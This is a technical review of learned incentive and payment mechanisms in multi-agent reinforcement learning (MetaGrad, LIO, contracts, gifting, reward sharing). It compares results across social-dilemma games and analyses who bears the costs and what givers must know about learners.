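For ER(5, 2) this is 30 − 2 − 2(1 + e) = 26 − 2e. For ER(10, 5) it is 50 − 5 − 5(1 + e) = 40 − 5e. Over eight runs, MetaGrad reached about 26 in the five-player game and about 40 in the ten-player one. Both scores are net of payments; before payments, the five players' extrinsic rewards add up to 28. The published settings are the same for both games, which suggests that doubling the number of players required no new tuning.

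Yang and colleagues also tracked the payments in ER(2, 1). For most of training, the player who ended up at the lever received slightly more than 1 for pulling it, and payments to the player who left fell to zero. LIO's cooperators were eventually paid less than they lost by pulling. The planner's incentives made it worthwhile to keep pulling the lever, so cooperation did not depend on the player at the lever failing to explore.

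In Cleanup with two players on the 7 by 7 map, the planner achieved a high total extrinsic reward over ten runs, with one player earning incentives for cleaning while the other collected apples. The players shared a single policy network, so they could take different roles only because their observations differed, for example when one stood nearer the river. Sharing a network also simplified the planner's task, since it had only one set of policy parameters to influence.

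Yang and colleagues also tried MetaGrad on Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy, though they do not know whether it is a social dilemma. On average over four runs, MetaGrad's taxes produced a better combination of productivity and equality than the US federal tax schedule or a planner using ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Yang and colleagues mainly compared their planner with "dual-RL", a planner that learns by ordinary reinforcement learning while the players learn. One version could give each player any reward between 0 and 2. The other chose a reward for each of the three moves from a fixed set of amounts. Both failed in Escape Room.

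A planner of this kind gets no credit for payments that work only in later episodes, and payments below the threshold don't change behaviour. In the version with payments of 0, 1.1 or 2, only three of the 27 possible price lists cross the threshold for a player at the start. The payment for pulling the lever must exceed the payment for staying by more than 1, and must also exceed the payment for trying the closed door. A planner that keeps switching between lists gives the players no consistent reason to pull.

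In the other version, the planner draws each payment at random around an average set by its network. If the network starts with outputs near zero, the average payment is about 1 for every move. Individual payments often exceed 1, but pulling the lever gains a player nothing extra on average.

Only one of the eight runs succeeded, and it had the same random seed as the hyperparameter search. The search started with 128 random settings, trained each for 8,000 episodes, dropped the worse half and repeated this until one was left, using about two million episodes in total. When a method works only by luck, such a search can easily pick settings that worked with one sequence of random numbers, and a run with the same seed may repeat that luck. The single success is therefore weak evidence that the method can solve the game.

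In Cleanup, the dual-RL planner never found suitable incentives. The players sometimes fired the cleaning beam but competed for apples as soon as any grew, and their total reward stayed low.

Baumann and colleagues' 2018 rule did better than this at first but trained poorly with longer episodes. Yang and colleagues ran it on ER(2, 1) with the single-layer planner network of the published code. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad, and they stopped the runs after 6,000 episodes because training had become numerically unstable. Yang and colleagues had an interest in the comparison, but Ji and colleagues saw a similar failure in Wolfpack, and Baumann himself found training brittle in the Coin Game.

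### Harder games and a different result

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested MetaGrad on three harder games. In Harvest, seven players collect apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby, and the planner sets taxes on collecting. Clean Up also has seven players, and cleaning lowers a player's reward by 1 while an apple adds only 0.1. Contextual Escape Room has five players and three levers, only one of which works in each episode. Two players must be at that lever to open the door, and the highest possible total reward is 28 per step before payments.

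The table gives final scores averaged over ten runs. The score is the average reward per player in Harvest, the average number of apples collected in Clean Up, and the total extrinsic reward per step in Contextual Escape Room.

| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Contextual Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGrad | 16.5 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.7 | 43.9 | 23.5 |
| Trial and error over fixed price lists | 44.0 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
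| Language model (GPT-4o mini) | 46.4 | 35.6 | 25.3 |

MetaGrad did not converge in any of the games, while ordinary reinforcement learning worked in all of them. This is mostly because Gasztowtt and colleagues let the players adapt to each new price list before measuring the result for every planner except MetaGrad. The planner's reward then reflects the list it has just chosen, which removes the delay that made dual-RL fail. Yang and colleagues called this procedure ideal but said it required too much training. In Harvest and Clean Up, Gasztowtt and colleagues reduced the training needed for each list by first training the players on many different price lists, after which they could adapt in 5 or 20 episodes. In Contextual Escape Room, players learned from scratch for hundreds of episodes every time.

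The language models also had the advantage of a prompt that described the game. They proposed a price list, saw the result and proposed another. In Harvest, GPT-4o mini settled after about 36,000 evaluation steps, while the ordinary planner took 984,000. These counts leave out the players' adaptation, which takes up most of the play.

MetaGrad could not use this procedure because it would have had to differentiate through every adaptation step, which takes a lot of memory and weakens the gradient. Its players instead learned for a single episode between planner updates. The comparison therefore shows that letting players adapt can beat looking one step ahead, but it is weaker evidence about which planner would do better if the players could not start afresh for each trial.

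Gasztowtt and colleagues' account of why MetaGrad failed is more useful than the scores. In Escape Room, the gradient raised the payments for the lever and the door together until both reached their caps. The planner pays for the door, even though leaving already earns 10, because moving a player there from the start raises the expected total. Suppose that each of the five players in ER(5, 2) picks the lever, the door or the start with equal probability in a single round. Moving one player from the start to the lever raises the expected total by about 5.5, and moving that player to the door instead raises it by about 3.5. But when both payments are equally high, a player gains nothing by choosing the lever over the door, and nobody pulls it.

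The cost term limits the planner's spending and also separates the two payments. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that without it, MetaGrad fails even on the original Escape Room. With a cost term and careful tuning, they got MetaGrad to open the door in their version of the game as long as the working lever stayed the same. When the working lever changed between episodes, every cost setting they tried drove all payments to zero before the planner had learned to follow the change.

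In Clean Up, the planner failed in a different way. It started by paying about 1.5 for every kind of action, including doing nothing useful. It lowered the payment for doing nothing useful too slowly, so the players stopped moving, and with no apples collected the gradient carried almost no information. Higher learning rates made training unstable. In Harvest, a few runs matched the other planners, but in others the planner raised one tax so far that the players stopped collecting.

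Gasztowtt and colleagues were promoting their own method and concede that they may have missed the right settings. But their result for the original Escape Room is harder to dismiss because MetaGrad did best in that game. They also replaced MetaGrad's network there with a few trainable numbers, one per payment, and its performance did not change. A fixed payment for pulling the lever is enough to solve Escape Room, so success in that game is weak evidence of how well MetaGrad adapts its incentives to changing situations.

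*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the slower procedure. A hypergradient is the planner's gradient through the agents' responses, the kind of quantity MetaGrad estimates. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang prove that in their setting the planner can instead follow the gradient of the social cost with respect to the agents' actions. If the agents learn much faster than the incentives change, agents and incentives together converge to the social optimum, whatever rule the agents use to track their equilibrium.

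### Offering the payment before the move

The delay also disappears if players can see a payment offer before they act. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) builds a planner on contracts, which state in advance what a player will receive for each outcome. The players use Q-learning to estimate the long-run value of each action without the immediate payment, then add the offered payment. They can therefore respond to a new offer immediately, without further learning, and the planner can calculate their response from their estimates.

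The planner learns which action to recommend to each player, then works out the smallest payments that make following the recommendation the best choice, whatever the other player does. It can pay players but not fine them. Its reward gives the players' total reward ten times as much weight as the payments, so saving money never takes priority over cooperation.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a 7 by 7 Coin Game in which a player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for any other. The planner matched the total reward of players trained to maximise their joint reward, while paying out just over 30% of that total. The researchers then trained new players from scratch against the finished planner, without access to the players' internals. These players reached similar totals and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. Distributing the same budget as a fixed share of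 the players' total reward worked much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the planner needed small extra payments to keep the players from deviating.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies contracts to Cleanup. Its designer chooses how many additional agents to recruit and how heavily to tax the harvest, but must ensure that cleaners can expect to earn at least zero. Recruiting more agents made learning harder. With five recruits and a high tax, rewards rose gradually and varied more.

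### Rewards learned from ranked recordings

A designer can also learn the incentives before the players start to train. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, do this for two players who share a tree of 16 apples on an 8 by 8 grid. Apples are more likely to grow back when more of them remain, and the episode ends when someone eats the last one. The researchers want the group to keep doing well after a shock, an ability they call cooperative resilience.

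The data are 500 recordings of players who move at random for 1,000 steps. Halfway through each recording, a disruption removes some of the apples. The researchers score each recording against undisrupted play on four measures: how much each player ate, how many apples were left, how equally the players shared them and how long players waited between meals. They then combine the scores with a harmonic mean, so one bad score can greatly lower the result, and rank the recordings.

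They then look for a reward function that gives better-ranked recordings a higher total. In the version they finally chose, the function R is a weighted sum of six features, among them the number of apples left, each player's distance from the nearest apple and the density of apples around each player. The learning procedure picks the weights that minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − (R(better) − R(worse)))

over pairs of recordings, where R(better) and R(worse) are the total rewards the function assigns to the two. A pair adds nothing to the sum once the better recording leads by at least 1. During training, each player receives this learned reward, which is the same for both, plus its own reward for eating apples.

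The players learned with PPO, and the researchers tested them over 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps. At different times during the test, the researchers removed apples (as in the recordings), temporarily slowed regrowth, and made one player move at random for a while. Someone ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than under any of the alternatives. The players also ate more apples in total and kept the tree alive longer than players with the plain apple reward, random players, and players trained with QMIX, a method for teams that learn a joint value function. Their resilience score was significantly higher than those of the plain PPO players and the random players, but not significantly higher than that of the QMIX players.

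The researchers repeated the procedure with 400 recordings in a larger game with four players and three trees. Someone ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for plain PPO players. Average consumption rose from 16.7 to 22.9. Resilience rose from 0.81 to 0.89, but this increase was not statistically significant.

These gains owe a good deal to the researchers' knowledge of the game. They tried 27 combinations of reward function and learning procedure and chose the best on several criteria, including how often players ate the last apple. The chosen version used the six hand-picked features. Versions that learned from the raw state did worse, probably because 500 recordings were too few. Some versions scored well on resilience because their players hardly ate anything. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did not compare their method with MetaGrad or any other learned planner,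 and their scoring requires the full state of the game and the time of the disruption. They also did not penalize use of the learned reward, so the experiment does not show how much of it the players needed.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports a related result in the Commons Game, where players also harvest apples that regrow more slowly as they become scarce. Ordinary PPO players, who earn 1 per apple, kept overharvesting even after prolonged training. A reward model learned from data gave players less reward for eating an apple with few other apples nearby, which discourages harvesting where it does the most damage.

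## What incentives cost, who pays and who gains

The recipient gains the full amount of an incentive, because its learning rule treats the incentive like any other reward. The giver's loss varies. Some givers lose nothing because the incentive is newly created reward. Others count a fraction of it as a loss when they adjust their incentive functions, and a few have the full amount deducted from their own reward. The scores in the earlier sections therefore do not all measure the same thing.

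### Where the reward comes from

The table sets out how the main methods treat payments, first in the giver's learning and then in the published score.

| Method and game | Weight of payments in the giver's learning | Payments in the published score |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues' planner, matrix games | 0.0002, applied to the overall size of the incentives | Left out, and listed separately |
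| LIO, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | Left out, or cancelling between the players |
| LIO, Escape Room | 1, but with a learning rate one tenth of the gain's | Cancelling between the players |
| LIO, Cleanup | 0.0001 | Left out |
| Policy gradient with a give-reward action, Escape Room | 1, taken from the reward that the policy learns from | Cancelling between the players |
| MetaGrad, Escape Room | 1, also with a lower learning rate | Subtracted from the planner's score |

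In Cleanup, the weight is so small that the charge for giving incentives barely affects the harvester's learning objective. A harvester that gives the cleaner the maximum of 2 counts this as a loss of 0.0002, while an apple counts as 1. If it gave 2 at each of the 50 steps of an episode, the cleaner would receive 100 and the harvester would lose 0.01. Since the harvester can pick at most one apple per step, it would be giving away at least twice what it earned from apples.

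Yang and colleagues report only extrinsic reward, so none of this changes the collective return in Cleanup. It does change what the result means for the two players, because the harvester collects nearly all the apples while the cleaner receives reward that nobody had to give up. If the harvester had to give the cleaner some of its apples instead, the division of labour would survive only if the cleaner accepted fewer apples than its cleaning produced.

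LIO's small deduction for giving also makes the comparison with other methods less even than it looks. Agents with a give-reward action lost the full amount of every gift, while the LIO agent in Cleanup lost one ten-thousandth of it. A smaller deduction would probably not have made those agents succeed, since an ordinary learner gets no signal about giving even when it loses nothing by giving. But a Cleanup run in which LIO agents lost everything they gave would show how much of their advantage came from the learning rule and how much from the smaller deduction.

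### Why LIO charges the incentive function

Yang and colleagues charge the cost of incentives to the part of the agent that produces them, because they consider that part responsible. When an ordinary agent gives rewards as one of its actions, they argue that the policy should bear the cost instead, because the policy decides to give. They also mention a fixed budget as an alternative to a charge.

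This is a good argument about how to train the two parts, but a weaker description of what the agent gains overall. If the rewards it gives are subtracted from its own, the agent ends up with less, whichever part made the decision. Suppose leaving through the door were worth only 2 and required two players at the lever, each of whom needed a reward of 1.1 to go there. The policy would still learn to head for the door, because its training counts the gain of 2 but not the 2.2 given away. Only the incentive function could prevent this, and with a weight of 0.0001 on the rewards given, it would not.

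A weight near 1 would fix the accounting but usually shrink the payments to zero before they had any effect. The lever example used earlier to explain LIO shows how small the weight has to be. Player 2 pulls the lever with probability p and has learning rate β, and a pull raises player 1's reward by 11. After a pull, one more unit of payment raises player 1's predicted reward by

11 β p (1 − p)²

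and raises the charge by α. The payment grows only if α is the smaller number. With p = 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on α is about 0.155. The recipients in the Escape Room and Cleanup experiments had a learning rate of 0.0001, which lowers the limit to about 0.00015. The weights that worked for Yang and colleagues were 0.001 and 0.0001. The agreement is rough, since their episodes are longer and their policies are neural networks, but the order of magnitude is about right.

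The α that the giver needs therefore depends on how fast the recipient learns, so it is not a price in the ordinary sense. If the recipient learned half as fast, the giver would need half the α, even though the incentive was worth as much as before to both of them.

The limit also changes as the recipient learns. It is about 0.00001 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.9, so a weight of 0.0001 would push payments down before the recipient had tried the lever often enough, and again after the payments had worked. The Escape Room experiments trained the charge separately, so the formula does not apply directly, but there too the gain from paying fades once the recipient has settled, while the charge does not. This fits the late fall of LIO's payments below the 1 that a player loses at the lever. Yang and colleagues suggest that in some late episodes the giver may have learned that it no longer needed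 to pay.

They propose a weight that adapts during training, or a mechanism that delays the charge until the effect of the incentives is measurable. One reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper asked for something simpler, a sweep over values of α that shows the incentives and the collective return at each. Without one, it is hard to tell how wide the range of α that works is.

### One outcome, three totals

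In ER(5, 2), the game itself produces a total reward of 28, but MetaGrad's planner scores just under 26 because Yang and colleagues subtract the incentives it pays. They do this to make the comparison fair to the ordinary planners, whose reward already has their payments subtracted.

The missing 2 has gone to the players at the lever, so the five players together end up with slightly more than 30, although the game creates only 28. A planner that regards every unit it spends as lost, such as a government that raises its money through a costly tax, might count 26. A planner that cares about everyone equally, including whoever funds it, would count 28.

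If the players pay each other, the total stays at 28 however much they pay. If the three who leave split the cost equally, they each end up with about 9.33, and each player at the lever gets slightly more than 0. The score therefore depends on who pays, even when behaviour is identical. LIO players reached 17 in ER(5, 3), while a planner that induced the same moves would score just under 14.

Neither arrangement shares the gain evenly. A planner that minimises its spending leaves the players at the lever barely better off than if they had stayed at the start, while every player who leaves gains 10. MetaGrad's objective includes the total reward and the payments but not how the reward is divided between players, so it does not favour paying the players at the lever more.

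### Subsidies and fines

A planner that can punish defection can spend less than it would by paying for cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1, a subsidy of 1.1 for cooperating and a fine of 1.1 for defecting both make cooperation the better choice, but the amounts paid differ. The table gives the expected amounts per round for both players combined.

| Each player's probability of cooperating | Subsidies paid | Players' total with subsidies | Fines collected | Players' total with fines |
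|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 3.55 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 5.10 | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| 0.95 | 2.09 | 7.89 | 0.11 | 5.69 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 8.20 | 0 | 6.00 |

Once everyone cooperates, the subsidy costs the planner 2.2 a round, or 2,200 over a thousand rounds. That is more than half of the 4 units a round that cooperation adds to the players' total. The fine costs nothing because nobody defects, though the planner must still be ready to collect it. If random exploration makes each player defect 5% of the time, the planner collects only 0.11 a round on average.

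Fines lower the players' payoffs while they learn. When Baumann and colleagues' experiments start, each player cooperates a quarter of the time, and fines leave the two players with a total of 1.35, less than the 2 they would get from mutual defection without a planner. Players who could leave the game might do so before cooperation set in. Fines therefore suit a planner that can force players to take part, while players would accept subsidies voluntarily. Baumann and colleagues' planner combined the advantages of both by paying players first and punishing them later.

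The incentives in LIO and MetaGrad never go below zero. In a game where cooperating always lowers the cooperator's own payoff, these methods therefore have to keep giving rewards or rely on recipients that don't adapt when the rewards stop.

### When payments can fade

A giver that can only pay may still need to pay very little if it can make its payments conditional on what everyone does. Monderer and Tennenholtz's "k-implementation" (2004) studies an interested party that can commit to payments but not fines. Baumann and colleagues describe the work as examining which outcomes such a party can bring about with a given amount of money.

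The Stag Hunt is the easiest case. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 2. A player therefore prefers to cooperate if its partner does, and defects only for fear of cooperating alone. Suppose the planner promises 1.1 to any player who cooperates while the partner defects. Cooperating is now better against a defector (1.1 rather than 1) and was already better against a cooperator (3 rather than 2), so both players cooperate and the planner never has to pay.

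The same device fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. The planner has to offer each player more than 1 for mutual cooperation, the outcome it wants, so it spends more than 2 a round. In Chicken, with payoffs 3, 2, 3.5, 1, that gain is 0.5, so the planner must spend more than 1 a round. The planner doesn't need to promise anything for cooperating against a defector, because a Chicken player already prefers to do so.

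Payments alone can therefore fade to nothing if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no player would gain by being the only one to leave it. Otherwise, the lasting cost is at least the sum of what each player would gain by leaving on their own. By this rule, learned incentives can disappear without fines in the Stag Hunt, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Escape Room unless the recipients are poor at noticing their own interests.

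Even a payment that fades as players learn to cooperate costs something, because learners do not jump to the new best choice. If two players each cooperate with probability p, the promise in the Stag Hunt costs 2 × p(1 − p) × 1.1 a round, which is 0.41 at p = 0.25 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. For one-parameter policies like those in Baumann and colleagues' experiments, the chance of defecting shrinks roughly as 1/(βn) after n updates, and the payments shrink at the same rate. With β = 0.01, the promise costs about 150 between the 10,000th and the 20,000th round, or 0.015 a round, while a subsidy of 1.1 to each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would cost 22,000 over the same period. If the planner leaves the promise in place, the total keeps growing, although the average per round goes to zero. Players that keep exploring at a fixed rate also keep triggering payments.

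In a one-round game, a LIO player cannot promise to compensate a partner for being exploited and pay nothing otherwise, because its incentive function does not take the player's own current move as input. MetaGrad's planner observes every player's move, so it could in principle learn such a promise.

### Gifts that cost the giver

Lupu and Precup (2020) gave agents an extra action, called gifting, that rewards another agent, and left them to learn whether and how to use it through ordinary reinforcement learning. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two variants. In zero-sum gifting, an agent can give as often as it likes but loses as much reward as it gives. In budget gifting, each agent has an allowance for the episode that it can spend only on gifts. Giving doesn't reduce the agent's own reward, but its gifts have no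 effect once the allowance runs out.

According to *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), Lupu and Precup found that in Harvest, a game where apples regrow only if enough others remain, gifting worked best when the giver lost what it gave. Gifts that took no sacrifice produced less cooperation. Lupu and Precup offered two possible reasons: agents that lost what they gave fought more early in training, using the game's option of temporarily removing each other, and they experienced generosity earlier, which may have taught them restraint. The method needed very many opportunities to give, and Chelărescu doubts that real settings offer so many.

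Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) show in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that zero-sum gifts do not change the pure-strategy equilibria of a one-round game, meaning those in which no player randomizes. Whatever the others do, a player who gives an amount g ends up with g less than if it had made the same move and given nothing. Giving is therefore always the worse choice, and no such equilibrium includes a gift. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rational players will neither give nor cooperate.

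Gifts could still influence which equilibrium the players reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in a Stag Hunt where two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version of the game. Hunting is better than foraging only if the partner hunts with a probability above 3/4, 7/8 or 11/12 respectively. Each agent could give away 10 alongside its move. The agents learned with deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the value of each action. The researchers counted how many of 1,024 runs ended with everyone hunting.

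| Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, hunting alone gives −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Two players, −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two players, −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two players, −6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting was riskiest, did slight harm where the risk was low, and helped less as the group grew. Even in the best case, about four runs in five ended in the worse outcome. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to exploration, because gifts double the number of actions an agent has to try.

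They attribute the benefit to reduced risk: a gift softens the loss of an agent that hunts alone. On average, this cannot be how gifts work in the one-round game. Both players move at the same time, so a gift adds the same 10 to the recipient's payoff whether it hunts or forages. In the analysis with exact gradients, which also showed a benefit, gifts can act only through the giver's own learning. Giving away 10 lowers the giver's payoff so much that hunting and foraging without a gift both earn far more than the agent's average. Policy gradient then strengthens both, and favours whichever is already more likely. An agent that starts out inclined to hunt can therefore drift towards hunting even when its partner does not yet hunt reliably enough to make hunting the better choice. The ten-round game is different because an agent can respond to what its partner did in the previous round.

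So these experiments provide little evidence about using rewards to get others to cooperate, which is worthwhile only for an agent that considers how the recipient will behave later.

### Sharing rewards by contract

Players can also solve the problem by committing in advance. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), players sign a binding contract before the game that gives each of them a share of the others' rewards, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether to pay. The paper examines how much each player must give up before cooperation becomes the best choice whatever the others do.

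Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1 keeps a fraction s of its own reward and hands over the rest. Cooperating costs a player 1, of which it now feels only s, and gives the partner 3, of which it gets back 3(1 − s). Cooperation is the better choice if

3(1 − s) > s,

which means s must be below 3/4. Each player has to give up slightly more than a quarter of its reward. For their versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt, Willis and colleagues find that players may keep up to two thirds. With the payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2 from the LIO experiments, where cooperating gives the partner 2 instead of 3, the limit is also two thirds.

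When both players cooperate and each gives the other a quarter of its payoff of 3, both give and receive 0.75. The contract therefore has no net cost to them, whereas a planner would have to pay more than 2 a round to get the same outcome. Unlike a fixed payment, the contract also still works if all the payoffs become ten times as large, because it transfers a fraction of each payoff.

Larger groups need more sharing if everyone's cooperation benefits everyone else. In Willis and colleagues' three-player version, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two, and the largest share of its own reward that a player can keep falls to 3/5. The same calculation for n players, with the benefit of 3 spread evenly, gives a limit of 3/(n + 2). In Baumann and colleagues' ten-player game, each player could keep only a quarter, while a planner's subsidy would still be just over 1 per player.

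How much players can keep depends on who receives the shares. In a second three-player version, each player's cooperation gives the whole 3 to one neighbour. If players share equally, each can again keep at most 3/5, but if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep up to 3/4, the same as with two players. Willis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest such arrangement for any game that fits their definition. A LIO player could learn to concentrate its payments in the same way, but MetaGrad's planner could not.

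Willis and colleagues derived this result for rational players, without training any learning agents. It requires a reward that players can transfer and value equally, and some means of enforcement, such as law, a smart contract or programs that can inspect each other. Their definition of a social dilemma also requires every additional cooperator to raise the group's total. This excludes Escape Room and any other game whose best outcome needs some players not to cooperate.

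### When only one player can pay

When two LIO players play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each pays the other, so their payments largely cancel and both end up with close to −1, the reward for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues also paired one LIO player with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which can receive incentives but not give them. The LIO player learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate, and the pair's joint reward was near −3.

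That figure cannot include the incentives the partner received unless they were also deducted from the giver. The partner needs at least 1 more for cooperating than for defecting, so without the deduction the total would be above −2. A total near −3 fits the extrinsic rewards of one defector (0) and one cooperator (−3), whether the payment is left out or moved from one player's account to the other's. The total doesn't show how each player fared, which depends on the size of the payment and on whether the LIO player loses it. Yang and colleagues give the joint reward for this pair but not the payment. The table shows the possible payoffs per round.

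| Payment for cooperating | LIO player, payment deducted | LIO player as its own learning counts it | Ordinary learner, payment included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 (the ceiling) | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Without incentives, both players would end up with −2. If the payment is deducted from the payer's reward, both gain as long as it lies between 1 and 2. Their combined gain is 1, and the size of the payment determines how they split it. But in this experiment the weight on payments was zero, so nothing kept the payment below 2. A LIO player that paid the full 3 would be worse off than under mutual defection, even though its score under the learning rule would be 0, the best possible.

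If the payment stays close to 1, the recipient gains almost nothing. With real payments, the LIO player then does no better against a partner that cannot pay than against another LIO player, while the partner's payoff and the pair's total are both lower by 1. With free payments, the LIO player gets 0 instead of −1, so it would have reason to prefer partners that cannot pay.

For comparison, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agent and the naive learner it faced in the repeated game scored −2.82 in total, slightly better than −3, and the naive learner gained nearly half a unit. Shaping a partner through play rather than rewards left the partner a little better off there, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

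The recipient fared worse in the asymmetric Escape Room, where it got less reward than if it had never left the start. If the giver loses the reward it gives away, it therefore ended up with more than the pair's combined reward.

### Recipients that cannot refuse

LIO assumes that recipients accept every incentive. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might accept only some of them, depending on what it thinks of the giver. Chelărescu warns that an agent that learns from rewards given by other agents has to trust their judgement, and a self-interested agent could teach it a policy that benefits the teacher. In his example from Harvest, one agent with an unlimited supply of gifts rewards the others for exploring too little and keeps most of the apples for itself. The example is hypothetical, but the pairing of LIO with an ordinary learner has some of its features.

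Being able to refuse payments would not have helped the recipient in either of the LIO pairings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient does slightly better by taking the payment than by refusing it, given that its partner will defect anyway. It lacks a way to pay its partner in return. In Escape Room, exploring more would have protected the recipient better than a veto, because the recipient would have kept trying the alternative after its payments fell.

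Requiring agents to give up some of their own reward to make gifts limits Chelărescu's scenario. An agent that had to give up an apple for every apple's worth of reward could still mislead the others, but only while the apples it gained covered its gifts. There is no such check if the supply is unlimited or the weight is 0.0001. The same is true of planners. Chelărescu points out that Baumann and colleagues' planner is safe only if it is benevolent, and that players who cannot refuse its rewards and punishments need to be able to see what model of them it uses. He considers competing planners as a remedy, but warns that they might compete to deceive the players who choose between them.

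## What the giver must know about how others learn

LIO, MetaGrad and the planner from Baumann and colleagues all calculate how a small change in a payment would alter a recipient's next learning step. This requires detailed knowledge of the recipient and assumptions about it, including that it fully accepts every payment. The table lists what each giver must know or assume.

| What the giver uses or assumes | 2018 planner | LIO | MetaGrad |
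|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients' policy parameters and gradients | Needed | Needed, but a decentralised version estimates the parameters | Needed |
| Recipients' observations | The full state and every move | What each recipient saw and did | What each player saw and did |
| Recipients' extrinsic rewards | Needed, because the planner maximises their sum | Needed to replay each recipient's update | Needed for both purposes |
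| Recipients' update rule | Plain gradient ascent | Policy gradient or actor-critic | Any rule the planner can replay and differentiate |
| Recipients' step size | Known | Known | Known |
| Updates between changes to the incentives | One | One | Any fixed number, but one in every experiment |
| Response to incentives | Adds them in full to its own reward | Adds them in full to its own reward | Learns from a reward that varies smoothly with them |

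MetaGrad has the loosest assumption about the update rule, requiring only that the players' rewards can be differentiated with respect to the incentives. But the planner's program replays each player's update, so its programmer must know the rule. In one version of the simulated economy, Yang and colleagues left a memory layer out of the players' policy networks because it would have complicated the planner's gradients. They could do this only because they had built the players as well as the planner.

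### Where the assumptions enter the gradient

Most of the assumptions enter LIO's gradient through its first factor, the effect of the payments on the recipient's parameters:

∇_{ηᵢ} θ̂ⱼ = β Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ(t) | oⱼ(t)) (∇_{ηᵢ} Gⱼ(t))ᵀ

The step size is β. The term ∇ log πⱼ depends on the recipient's parameters and observations. The term ∇Gⱼ assumes that the recipient counts each incentive in full, and the whole formula assumes a single policy-gradient update.

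The recipient's extrinsic reward drops out of this expression because only the payments in the sum Gⱼ depend on ηᵢ. The giver needs the extrinsic reward only to calculate the recipient's updated policy. If steps are small, the updated policy is almost the same as the old one, so a mistake about the extrinsic reward should do little harm.

If the giver is wrong about a recipient's step size, it still predicts the right direction for its gain but misjudges the gain's size relative to the charge for giving incentives. In the one-decision lever example, with β = 0.1, one more unit of incentive after a pull raises player 1's predicted reward by 0.155. If the charge is 0.1 per unit, the incentive grows. If player 1 wrongly believes that β is 0.05, the predicted gain is only 0.077 and the incentive shrinks, even though increasing it would have been worthwhile. With several recipients, the giver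 also puts too much weight on those it wrongly believes learn fast. This matters most for MetaGrad, whose planner sets one incentive per kind of action for everyone.

A giver makes a similar error if it counts only one update when a recipient makes several between changes to the incentives. Ten small updates have roughly ten times the effect of one, so the giver underestimates the benefit of its incentives. If the updates are large, it also ignores that each update after the first starts from a policy the incentives have already changed.

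The recipient's optimiser can matter more than either of these. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bonus of 0.5 slows a plain gradient learner's drift towards defection, so the look-ahead planner keeps raising it. A player using Adam would defect about as quickly with that bonus as with none, because Adam's steps stay about the same size however weak a steady gradient is. A planner that assumed plain gradient steps would keep raising the bonus for a benefit that does not occur. This would still turn out well if the bonus passed 1 before the charge or the cap stopped it, but otherwise the bonus would be wasted. Noisy gradients reduce this insensitivity to the bonus, since Adam's steps then depend on how consistent the gradient is.

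In their 2020 and 2021 studies, Yang and colleagues trained the players' policies in Escape Room and Cleanup by plain gradient descent, so the players learned the way the giver assumed.

### Recipients that estimate values

A Q-learner usually picks the action with the highest estimated value. A small change in a payment changes the estimate, but the choice stays the same until another action's estimate becomes the highest. The giver's gradient through that choice is therefore zero almost everywhere.

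In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(τQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value and τ sets how strongly the player favours actions with higher estimated values. These probabilities change smoothly with the payments, so the planner can differentiate through the Q-learning update. The appendix derives the update but includes no experiment.

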